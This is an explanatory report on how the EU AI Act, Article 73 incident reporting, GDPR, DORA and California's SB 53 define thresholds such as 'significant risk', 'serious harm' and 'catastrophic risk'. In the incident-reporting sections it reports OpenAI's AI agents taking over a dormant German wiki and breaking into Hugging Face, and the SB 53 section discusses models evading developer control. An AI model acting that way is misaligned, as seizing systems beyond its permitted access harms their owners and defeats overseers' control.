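Even with an agreed severity scale and unit of exposure, the method would not account for what makes the harm discriminatory. A tool that wrongly denies a job to 0.9% of applicants of every age gets the same risk level as one that does so only to people over 50. An authority could write a scenario for each age group and compare the probabilities, but the regulation requires it to keep only the highest risk level, which discards the comparison.

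## "Significant risk of harm" in the EU AI Act

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm, but the Act has no table like the one product inspectors use to turn the two into a risk level. It gives no number for a "significant risk of harm" in Article 6(3), for harm that is "reasonably likely" in Article 5 or for an "acceptable" remaining risk in Article 9. The European Commission has been explaining these phrases since 2025, mostly through examples and lists of factors.

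### Three readings of "combination"

Gasiola and colleagues describe three ways to combine probability and severity. The simplest is expected harm, the sum of each outcome's probability times its severity. A system would be high-risk if the total exceeded a threshold, but the Act does not specify a threshold or a unit of severity. In its 2021 impact assessment for the Act, the Commission considered that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

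A second reading, balancing, also counts the good that a system does. The authority compares the expected harm with the benefits of the system's purpose, then considers how much harm regulation would prevent and what it would cost companies and regulators. Suppose a tool does 100 units of harm a year and 60 units of good, and the high-risk duties would cut the harm to 30 at a cost of 20. The tool does a net 40 units of harm without regulation and a net 10 units of good with the duties, after subtracting their cost. A ban would bring both harm and good to zero, so the duties are the best choice. Parts of the Act seem to follow this logic. It bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, even though the software may be identical and just as intrusive in those cases.

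Under the third reading, the severity-first approach, probability matters only if the harm is grave enough. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act mostly works this way. With some exceptions, it bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, however unlikely they are to harm any one passer-by. Its list of high-risk uses also consists of uses that can affect people severely. Expected harm can't explain the police ban, because it gives little weight to grave but improbable intrusions.

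Their own proposal puts severity first but also weighs harm against the system's purpose. The two could conflict, since a useful enough purpose might outweigh even a very severe harm. But under the proposal, no purpose outweighs the harm when a system violates the core of a fundamental right.

The AI Act leaves much of the risk assessment to the companies that make and use AI, which may let them choose how to interpret probability. Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in anything from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices. They warn that this invites "risk hacking" and could leave systems in too low a risk class. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder to hide an unfavourable estimate.

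### A checklist about the system's task

For the exemption in Article 6(3), the Commission has proposed to do without an estimate of probability. Annex III of the Act lists specific uses of AI in eight fields, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who receives public benefits. A system that its provider intends for one of these uses is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it for posing no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article then lists four conditions. These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May:

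| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Checking a decision and offering a substantially different one |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Searching officials' completed eligibility checks for inconsistencies | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
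| It prepares for an assessment | Showing an official the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A system that meets just one of these conditions may be exempt from high-risk classification, even though "certain risks might remain". According to paragraph 88 of the draft, there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether a system poses a significant risk beyond these conditions, so a system that meets none of them is high-risk even if it is safe.

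The probability of harm therefore does not affect whether a system is exempt. The recruitment tool in the earlier example had a 0.9% chance of wrongly costing a qualified older applicant a job. Because it ranks CVs, it goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and it would still be high-risk if that chance were 0.0009%. Gasiola and colleagues read the article differently, suggesting that a listed system could leave the high-risk class if its harmful effects turned out to be improbable. Paragraph 88 would rule this out.

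All four conditions are based on the idea that a system is unlikely to do much harm if it doesn't materially influence a decision. The Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and with this idea in mind. It allows the most substantive role under the third condition, where a system may compare a human assessment with earlier ones, and so lead someone to change it, but only once the assessment is complete. A person must then properly review both the discrepancy and the evidence behind the original decision.

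Under the Act, a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as people's performance at work, health or reliability, as many hiring and credit-scoring tools do. Under the draft, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk duties by splitting a system into modules that look harmless separately. The Commission would treat the modules as one system if together they materially influence decisions about individuals, and it would apply the same principle to AI agents that work together. Adding a human reviewer to a system that otherwise meets none of the conditions would not qualify it for the exemption either.

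### What the checklist gains and loses

The main advantage of the checklist is that a provider can apply it before it has any data on harm. The provider knows what it designed the system to do, and an inspector can compare its claim with the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. Nobody has to choose between the risk per decision and the risk per year, or estimate how often an official will catch a mistake. A company also can't lower a system's risk class by running fewer tests. Because the same question will come up for thousands of systems, settling it in advance with something close to a rule makes sense.

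The drawback is that the checklist doesn't account for how well a system works. For example, a benefits office might use two tools. The first converts scanned applications into text and misreads a crucial figure in 1 of every 500. The second recommends whether to approve a claim and is wrong in 1 of every 10,000. If officials catch nine in ten of the errors either tool makes, and the rest lead to wrongful refusals, an applicant has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a wrongful refusal because of the first tool and a 1 in 100,000 chance because of the second. The second tool would be high-risk and subject to duties to manage risks and provide human oversight. The first would probably qualify as a narrow procedural tool and avoid those duties, even though it poses twenty times the risk of a wrongful refusal.

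The checklist also contains vague terms, such as "narrow", "preparatory" and "proper" review. The Commission's draft would let a system flag incomplete forms so that an office can return them to applicants. If the system instead moved those forms to the bottom of the pile, the order could affect who gets a school place, and it would be harder to say whether the task is still procedural. But such a dispute is about what the system does, which an inspector can observe, rather than how often it will cause harm.

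The opportunities for risk hacking also change. Providers assess their own systems under Article 6(3), and the assessment depends on the purpose they declare. A company that can no longer manipulate a probability may be tempted to describe a ranking as "sorting" or a recommendation as "background information". Inspectors who check these descriptions should find such mislabelling easier to detect than a favourable statistical assumption.

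For systems that help officials or employers make decisions about people, the trade seems worthwhile. A tool's influence on the decision is a reasonable, if imperfect, sign of how much harm it can do. Influence is a poorer guide for some other systems on the list, such as safety components in the supply of water or gas. The main danger there is a malfunction, which can be disastrous even if the component influences no one's decision.

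### Harm that is "reasonably likely"

Probability still matters for two of the Act's nine bans, those on manipulating or deceiving people and on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to cause it. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists all nine prohibited practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, followed on 2 December 2026.

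The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices leave "significant harm" to case-by-case judgment, based on factors such as how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the victims are. The guidelines give no percentage for "reasonably likely". American courts and jurors have understood "likely" to mean anything from a small chance to well above 50%, and nothing in the Act prevents similar disagreement among the authorities of 27 countries.

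The Act also doesn't specify whether the probability of harm is for each person or across everyone who uses the system. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities refers to harm to "that person or another person", which suggests considering one person at a time. The chatbot in the first section seriously harmed about 1 user in 10,000 each year, and few people would call harm to any given user likely. But the ban covers selling a system as well as using it, and a company that sells this chatbot to 18 million people is practically certain to harm someone.

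A mass-market product will rarely meet the "reasonably likely" part of the test if authorities consider each user separately, but nearly every popular product will meet it if they consider all users together. Even under the second approach, a product is illegal only if it also manipulates people or exploits a vulnerability, distorts their behaviour and causes the harm by doing so. An ordinary chatbot that gives one user terrible advice would therefore not automatically be illegal.

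The ban covers a system that "causes" significant harm as well as one that is "reasonably likely" to cause it. An authority that can prove a system caused significant harm therefore doesn't need to show that the harm was likely. The "reasonably likely" test matters most when an authority wants to act before anyone has been harmed.

### Foreseeable misuse and acceptable risk

Once a system is classified as high-risk, its provider must estimate probabilities. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them and reduce them. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but the Act lets the provider choose them.

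The provider has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as normal use. The Act defines this as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition is circular because it explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards organisations CEN-CENELEC, adds that misuse can be intentional and that providers should consider every type of relevant user. An employer might use a tool built for shortlisting applicants to decide whom to dismiss. A provider could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable, but neither the Act nor the draft's definition specifies how probable a misuse must be before the provider has to plan for it.

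CEN-CENELEC's draft standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels", but would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptability. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, takes the same approach. Device manufacturers have worked with it for years, but they often have clinical evidence, and outside bodies check the riskier devices before sale. AI providers will check their own compliance for most of the uses in Annex III.

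Two companies could therefore sell similar hiring tools, one accepting a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant and the other 1 in 1,000, and both might comply with the standard. If the Commission officially recognises the final version, companies that follow it will have a presumption of conformity. An authority that considered 1 in 100 too high would have to overcome that presumption without a number of its own. Gasiola and colleagues warn about a similar situation. Having to set and document the criteria should at least make it harder for a company to change them after seeing its test results.

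### How much risk reduction is enough

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2024), written before the Act was final, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino considered the Commission's original proposal to make providers eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable, because providers can nearly always do a little more. They preferred the European Parliament's version, under which the residual risk had to be "reasonably" judged acceptable.

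A reasonableness test compares the risk with the cost of reducing it and the benefits of the system. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 80 of every 10,000 qualified applicants. Spending €100,000 on better testing would cut that to 40, and spending another €5 million would cut it to 39. The provider must spend both sums if "as far as possible" is read strictly. Under a reasonableness test, it must almost certainly spend the first but could skip the second, unless so many people apply that preventing one wrongful rejection per 10,000 qualified applicants is worth €5 million.

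The final Act follows neither version exactly. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which resembles the Commission's proposal. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", without the word "reasonably". A court could still read reasonableness into "acceptable", but the reference to technical feasibility is some reason not to.

Fraser and Villarino's test would not produce a number either. It draws on negligence law, where courts have worked out what "reasonable" means over many decades of cases. AI providers will have no such body of decisions when the duties begin. Fraser and Villarino also argue that judgments about acceptable risk need public legitimacy, through detailed guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. That is a good reason not to leave the judgment to providers alone, since a company that saves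 money by tolerating a 1 in 100 error rate sees that rate differently from an applicant who loses a job because of it.

### Assessing the effect on rights

Some organisations that use high-risk systems ("deployers" in the Act) must separately assess the effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for this assessment on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

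*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero (2026), offers EU-funded researchers a method based on ranking. The document carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores, and does not average the results across rights.

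Averaging would make a system look mild if it seriously threatened one right but barely affected five others, so it is better to keep the ratings separate. But the four levels are still defined in words. Two assessors who agree that a harm will affect 1 person in 200 could rate its likelihood differently unless each level is given a probability range, as in the product-safety table.

### When the duties begin

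The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, start on 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was the lack of standards. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, came out that month, and the others were still in development. The risk-management standard has been open to formal comment since May 2026, and iTeh's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry, gives a planned publication date of 30 March 2027. If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have about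 eight months to apply the standard. Applying it will give them a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

The public has had limited access to this work. Germany's standards institute took comments on the draft until 11 November 2026 and sells its edition from €173.40 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters more because the draft lets providers decide what risk is acceptable, and people outside the industry have an interest in how strictly the standard controls that choice.

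### Who settles the meaning

The Commission's guidelines on Article 6 are late too. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until May. It later extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the main developments up to 24 November, and the adoption of the guidelines is not among them. Paragraph 88 is therefore still a draft that the Commission could change.

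Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission. They have a reason to do so, because Article 80 of the Act requires them to check a system against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines when they doubt a provider's claim to an exemption.

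A provider that disagrees can go to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. The duties don't begin until December 2027, so a ruling on Article 6(3) is unlikely before 2029. Until then, companies will have to decide how far to rely on the Commission's interpretation.

A provider could argue from the Act's wording that a tool with real influence on decisions but very little potential for harm should also be exempt. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". "Including" suggests that there are other ways to qualify, and Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, mentions one, which is not substantially harming the interests that the Act protects. The four conditions, however, deal mainly with influence on decisions. The provider could add that the Act defines risk by probability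 and severity, and that paragraph 88 leaves both out.

However, the Commission has the better argument. The Act lets it add a new condition if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems meet none of the existing four conditions but still pose no significant risk. The Commission would have little need for that power if providers could already claim an exemption on other grounds. EU courts also tend to read exceptions to protective rules narrowly. If the Court of Justice sided with the provider, companies could seek exemptions by showing that their systems rarely harm anyone, and authorities would have to decide how rare the harm must be to qualify.

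## "Serious harm" in AI incident reporting

A provider can spend months deciding whether its system is high-risk under the AI Act. If something goes wrong once the system is in use, the provider has at most 15 days, and sometimes only two, to decide whether the harm was serious enough to report to a market surveillance authority. It must judge how serious the harm was and whether the AI caused it, but it doesn't have to predict the harm, which has already happened.

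Article 3(49) of the Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not define "serious", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has broadly criticised the vague wording. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and let companies comment until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

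The deadlines below come from the EU AI Act's *Article 73* and the interpretations from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*.

| Harm | Interpretation in the draft | Latest report after the provider learns of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No further test of severity | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | For example, an injury that requires a hospital stay | 15 days |
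| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Both serious and irreversible | 2 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Significant interference on a large scale | 15 days, or 2 if it is widespread across several countries |
| Serious harm to property | Mainly loss of use, with damage above 5% of the purchase price | 15 days |
| Serious harm to the environment | Factors such as extent, duration and reversibility | 15 days |

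### Health, infrastructure and rights

The Commission adapted its list of serious health harms from EU guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, hospitalisation, and psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities. Busy staff can easily apply the hospitalisation threshold, because a hospital either admitted the person or did not. Another item, "temporary or permanent impairment" of a body function, has no minimum duration, so a sprained wrist could qualify. That injury would probably be level 2 of 4 in the product-safety table. A lower threshold is easier to defend for incident reporting, because a report costs a company much less than a recall.

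For infrastructure, the examples of a "serious" disruption include "disruption in social and economic activities", which describes almost any large outage, so the word "irreversible" excludes far more cases. The Commission would treat a disruption as irreversible when physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt, when essential records can't be restored, or when a power substation would take years to replace. A three-day national blackout would not qualify if it did no lasting damage, although any deaths it caused would count separately. A provider that can't tell within two days whether the damage is permanent should still send an initial report.

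The fundamental-rights category doesn't contain the word "serious", so a literal reading could cover a single unlawful use of one person's data. The Commission would limit it to infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action from them. That aim is sensible, and the term "serious incident" gives it some support, but the draft doesn't give a number for "large scale". Providers might therefore disagree about whether to report the biased hiring tool in the earlier example, which denied jobs to about 22 of 1,000 qualified older applicants.

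### What 5% of the purchase price does

The draft gives a percentage only for property damage, and it is a minimum. Damage is serious if the property "can no longer be used for its intended purpose". The cost of repair or loss of value is "not decisive", but "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price".

Suppose an AI-controlled toy ruins a €20 lamp, and a faulty AI lift controller does €9 million of damage to an office tower that cost €200 million. The minimum is 5% of the price, which is €1 for the lamp and €10 million for the tower. The lamp passes both parts of the test because it is useless and has lost all its value. The damage to the tower is 450,000 times larger but fails because it is only 4.5% of the price.

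A proportional threshold allows for the fact that the same loss affects owners differently. Damage of €500 may put a courier's moped off the road but hardly matters to the owner of a factory. The percentage also screens out faults that are cheap to repair, such as a failed €2,000 circuit board that stops a €100,000 lift until someone replaces it. However, an object's price is a poor guide to what its owner can afford to lose, and the purchase price can be decades out of date. If one family bought its house for €30,000 in 1975 and the neighbours bought an identical one last year for €600,000, the minimum damage is €1,500 for the first house and €30,000 for the second.

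The result also depends on what counts as the damaged object. Damage of €9,000 is 9% of the lift's price but less than 0.005% of the tower's. The Commission lists other factors, including the effect on people's livelihoods and on surrounding areas, and adds in a footnote that seriousness should generally reflect the harm's scale and monetary value. An authority could use these factors to decide that the damage to the lamp isn't serious, but it would be harder to use them to decide that the damage to the tower is, because the 5% applies "in any case".

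### Whether the AI caused the harm

Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form would not have occurred" without the incident. The Commission adds in brackets "or reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred", which seems to equate "reasonably likely" with more probable than not. If so, this is the closest the Commission has come to putting a number on "reasonably likely", which also appears in the Act's ban on manipulative systems. In the draft, however, the words set a standard of proof for the cause of a past harm, not a risk threshold.

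A more-likely-than-not test can miss a pattern of harm when the provider applies it to one case at a time. Suppose an AI system ranks emergency calls incorrectly and delays ambulances for 100 people who die. Forty of them would have lived longer if help had come on time, but nobody can tell which 40. The chance that the error hastened the death is 40% in each case, so the provider would report none of the deaths, even though its system shortened 40 lives.

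Article 73 itself avoids this result for deaths by requiring a report as soon as the provider "suspects" a causal link. For other harms, it requires an established link or "the reasonable likelihood" of one. The legislature chose a lower standard of proof for the most serious harm. The draft repeats the 10-day deadline for deaths but omits the word "suspects", which the Commission should add.

The AI system also doesn't have to cause the harm directly. If a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a bank then refuses them a loan, the draft treats the system as an indirect cause. But a single refusal like this would not be reportable, because it isn't a large-scale interference with rights.

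### Incidents that other laws cover

Much of the physical harm AI might do falls outside Article 73. Makers of medical devices report injuries under the device rules, and under the AI Act they report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. The draft applies the same limit to AI in water, gas and electricity supply and to many financial firms, because other EU laws already require reports from them. Cars and aircraft are outside Article 73 altogether.

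These exclusions spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but for many systems the only harm left to report under the AI Act is the one whose threshold is hardest to measure. For example, a hospital's AI supplier will often have to decide whether an interference with rights was "large-scale" instead of looking for hospital admissions, which are easy to identify.

### No final version yet

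The Commission does not appear to have issued final guidance on serious incidents as of early December 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on digital public services, reported that the Commission would develop the guidance during 2026.

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its official text keeps Article 73's start date but postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Latvijas Banka therefore dates the reporting duty from December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other high-risk duties.

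Other parts of the draft are now out of date. It lists machinery among the products covered by Article 73, but the amending regulation moved machinery to a separate regime, and the Commission must add similar duties there. Some companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, instead of a national authority.

### Several numerical triggers at once

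EU financial law shows what a more numerical reporting duty could look like. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer failures and attacks. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, list four of its thresholds:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
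- at least two EU countries affected
- a financial impact above €100,000

Under the Commission regulation that sets these thresholds, an incident is normally major if it affects critical services and meets at least two thresholds. A 30-hour failure of a bank's payment service meets only one if it affects 500 of the bank's million clients, is confined to one country, and costs €20,000. If the same failure affects 150,000 clients, it meets two. Staff can check most of this from the bank's own records within hours.

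The client threshold also combines a percentage with an absolute figure, so a small bank meets it at 10% of clients and a very large one at 100,000 clients. If the AI guidance set its property minimum at 5% of the price or €100,000, whichever was lower, the damage to the office tower would easily exceed it.

However, DORA's numbers suit a narrow subject. Banks know who their clients are and when a service stopped working, but the provider of a hiring tool may not know who applied, who was rejected or why.

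### Thresholds that are untestable or too high

Gomez and colleagues argue that, to use the AI Act's fundamental-rights category, a developer would have to identify every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. They similarly object that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious harm" to health. The draft guidance partly addresses this by listing hospitalisation, but a developer seldom learns that a user has gone to hospital.

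California's SB 53 is at the other extreme, with thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but meets neither threshold.

They also object that reporting laws treat incidents one by one. At its peak, the image generator in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole series would rate 4 or 5. DORA deals with this by requiring firms to add together incidents that have the same root cause.

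To test such ideas, the researchers designed a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention and applied it to ten incidents. It escalated five, produced a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. Applying it took considerable judgment. For example, the flowchart escalated the Grok images as severe once the researchers assessed them together, although the images did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptions. The researchers also chose the incidents and rated them, so the test is better evidence of gaps in the laws than of how well the flowchart works.

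Some harms are ongoing rather than discrete events. OpenAI, for example, estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that level alone triggered a report, the authorities would receive one every week, and if it didn't, they would receive none. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting unusual changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. With a tolerance of 20%, for example, OpenAI would report if the share rose above 0.084%. This would catch a sudden deterioration after an update, but it treats the existing level as normal, and nobody yet knows what a normal level is. The researchers warn that without agreed definitions and data, developers will set their own baselines.

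### Breach notification under the GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has required organisations to report personal data breaches since May 2018. The threshold for reporting is based on probability rather than severity. An organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. It must also tell the people affected if a high risk is likely.

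Reporting rates under the same wording varied widely between countries. In a January 2020 survey, DLA Piper counted about 40,600 notifications in the Netherlands since the law took effect and fewer than 1,900 in Italy, which has more than three times as many people. The Dutch rate per person was more than 70 times the Italian one. That gap is too large to reflect only how often organisations lost data. Dutch organisations had been reporting breaches under a national law since 2016, and many Italian organisations probably either missed breaches or judged them harmless.

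Over-reporting appeared within months. In September 2018 Britain's data protection authority said it was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of them, the callers decided after talking to staff that their breach did not meet the threshold. Some organisations reported to be transparent, or because they believed they had to report everything. The penalties encourage over-reporting, because an organisation risks little by reporting a trivial breach but can be fined for reporting late. In 2020 Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it poorly.

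Regulators responded with examples rather than a percentage. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published 18 worked cases. In one, criminals encrypt a small manufacturer's files but copy nothing, and the firm quickly restores everything from a backup, so it need not notify anyone. In another, a hospital also has a backup, but the attack delays operations, so it must notify both the authority and the patients. Staff who have 72 hours to decide can look for the case closest to their own. The cases did not end the concern about over-reporting, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring firms to notify authorities only when a high risk is likely, with a deadline of 96 hours.

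### The first AI reports

Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a duty the draft guidance doesn't cover. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its AI agents had taken over. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identified serious property damage or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

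OpenAI had reasons to report anyway. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The code also requires companies to take account of near misses, a category that the Act lacks, as Hennis notes. As with the GDPR, a company unsure whether an incident meets the threshold may find it safer to report.

Regulators benefit from that caution only as long as companies choose to exercise it. OpenAI also told the AI Office about its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. According to Uuk, the Commission had by late November asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where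 they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

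## "Catastrophic risk" in the California and New York frontier AI laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train the largest AI models, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. The law gives no number for how likely a catastrophe must be, but this has mattered less than it might have because SB 53 doesn't forbid companies from releasing models that pose a catastrophic risk. The first disputes have been about whether OpenAI followed its own plan and whether it had to report an accident.

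### What the definition leaves open

Under the definition, reproduced in AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a "single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

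- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The word "foreseeable" could refer to a type of disaster or to the particular way it comes about. AI companies have warned for years that models might help someone make a biological weapon, so they can hardly call that danger unforeseeable. But if a model meant for designing pesticides generated a new nerve agent, its developer could argue that nobody foresaw this particular route. Requiring only the type of disaster to be foreseeable excludes almost nothing, while requiring the route to be foreseeable excludes surprises, which may be the most dangerous cases.

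"Material" could describe the probability alone or the probability and the severity together. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping to kill 60 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping to kill a million. The first disaster is a thousand times more likely, but the second model's expected death toll is higher, at 10 a year compared with 0.6. A court that looked only at probability might call the second risk immaterial. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material to investors depends on both how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. A California court could borrow that approach, though SB 53 doesn't require it to.

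The definition also specifies no time period, and it refers to the risk from "a frontier model", not from all of a company's models combined. If a company runs ten models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 100. A court that set the threshold for "material" at 1 in 500 a year would find that none of the ten poses a catastrophic risk.

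"Materially contribute" raises the question of what would have happened without the model. Suppose terrorists have a 2 in 10,000 chance each year of carrying out a deadly biological attack without AI, and a 3 in 10,000 chance if they use a certain model. The probability of an attack involving the model would be 3 in 10,000, but the model would raise the probability of an attack by only 1 in 10,000. An expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended looking at the increase, which it called the marginal risk. SB 53 partly does so by not counting a model's answer if the public could already find much the same information without using a foundation model, the broad class that includes the models behind chatbots. A company therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's would have given the same answer.

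The words "single incident" may exclude large harms that consist of many small ones. If a model acting on its own defrauded 100,000 people of $15,000 each, a prosecutor and the company would disagree about whether the $1.5 billion loss came from one incident or 100,000. The chatbot in the first section falls outside the definition partly because the 1,825 people it seriously harms each year are harmed in separate conversations.

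The requirement that the model act without human oversight narrows the definition further. If a criminal directs a model step by step to shut down a hospital's computers and 60 patients die, the attack would probably not count, because a human supervised it, unless the model had also escaped someone's control.

Even the $1 billion figure needs interpretation. SB 53 excludes falls in share prices but doesn't mention lost sales. A cyberattack that stopped card payments across the country for a week could cost shops billions without damaging anything they own.

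### How the wording changed

SB 53 succeeds SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The table compares three versions. It draws on two documents from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection: *SB 1047* (2024), which analyzes the bill and includes the committee's proposed amendments, and *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing that July.

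| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, early July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | "Unreasonable" | "Foreseeable and material" | "Foreseeable and material" |
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Financial damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion, to property |
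| Harms counted together | Related cyberattacks | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A "single incident" |
| Cyberattacks covered | Those on critical infrastructure | Those a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
| Duty when releasing a model | Not to release it if the risk is unreasonable | To explain the decision if release would pose a catastrophic risk | To publish a summary of the risk assessment |

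SB 1047 would have required companies to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". An earlier draft told companies to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The June committee worried that this only required them to try, so it replaced the word with a clear prohibition. It also removed an exemption that companies could have claimed by certifying their own models as safe, and it made outside audits compulsory from 2028.

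California's SB 1047 didn't define "unreasonable" with a number, but it would have had a state body explain the term. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes a new division that would issue guidance and standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks", which would have given developers something more specific to work from than the word itself.

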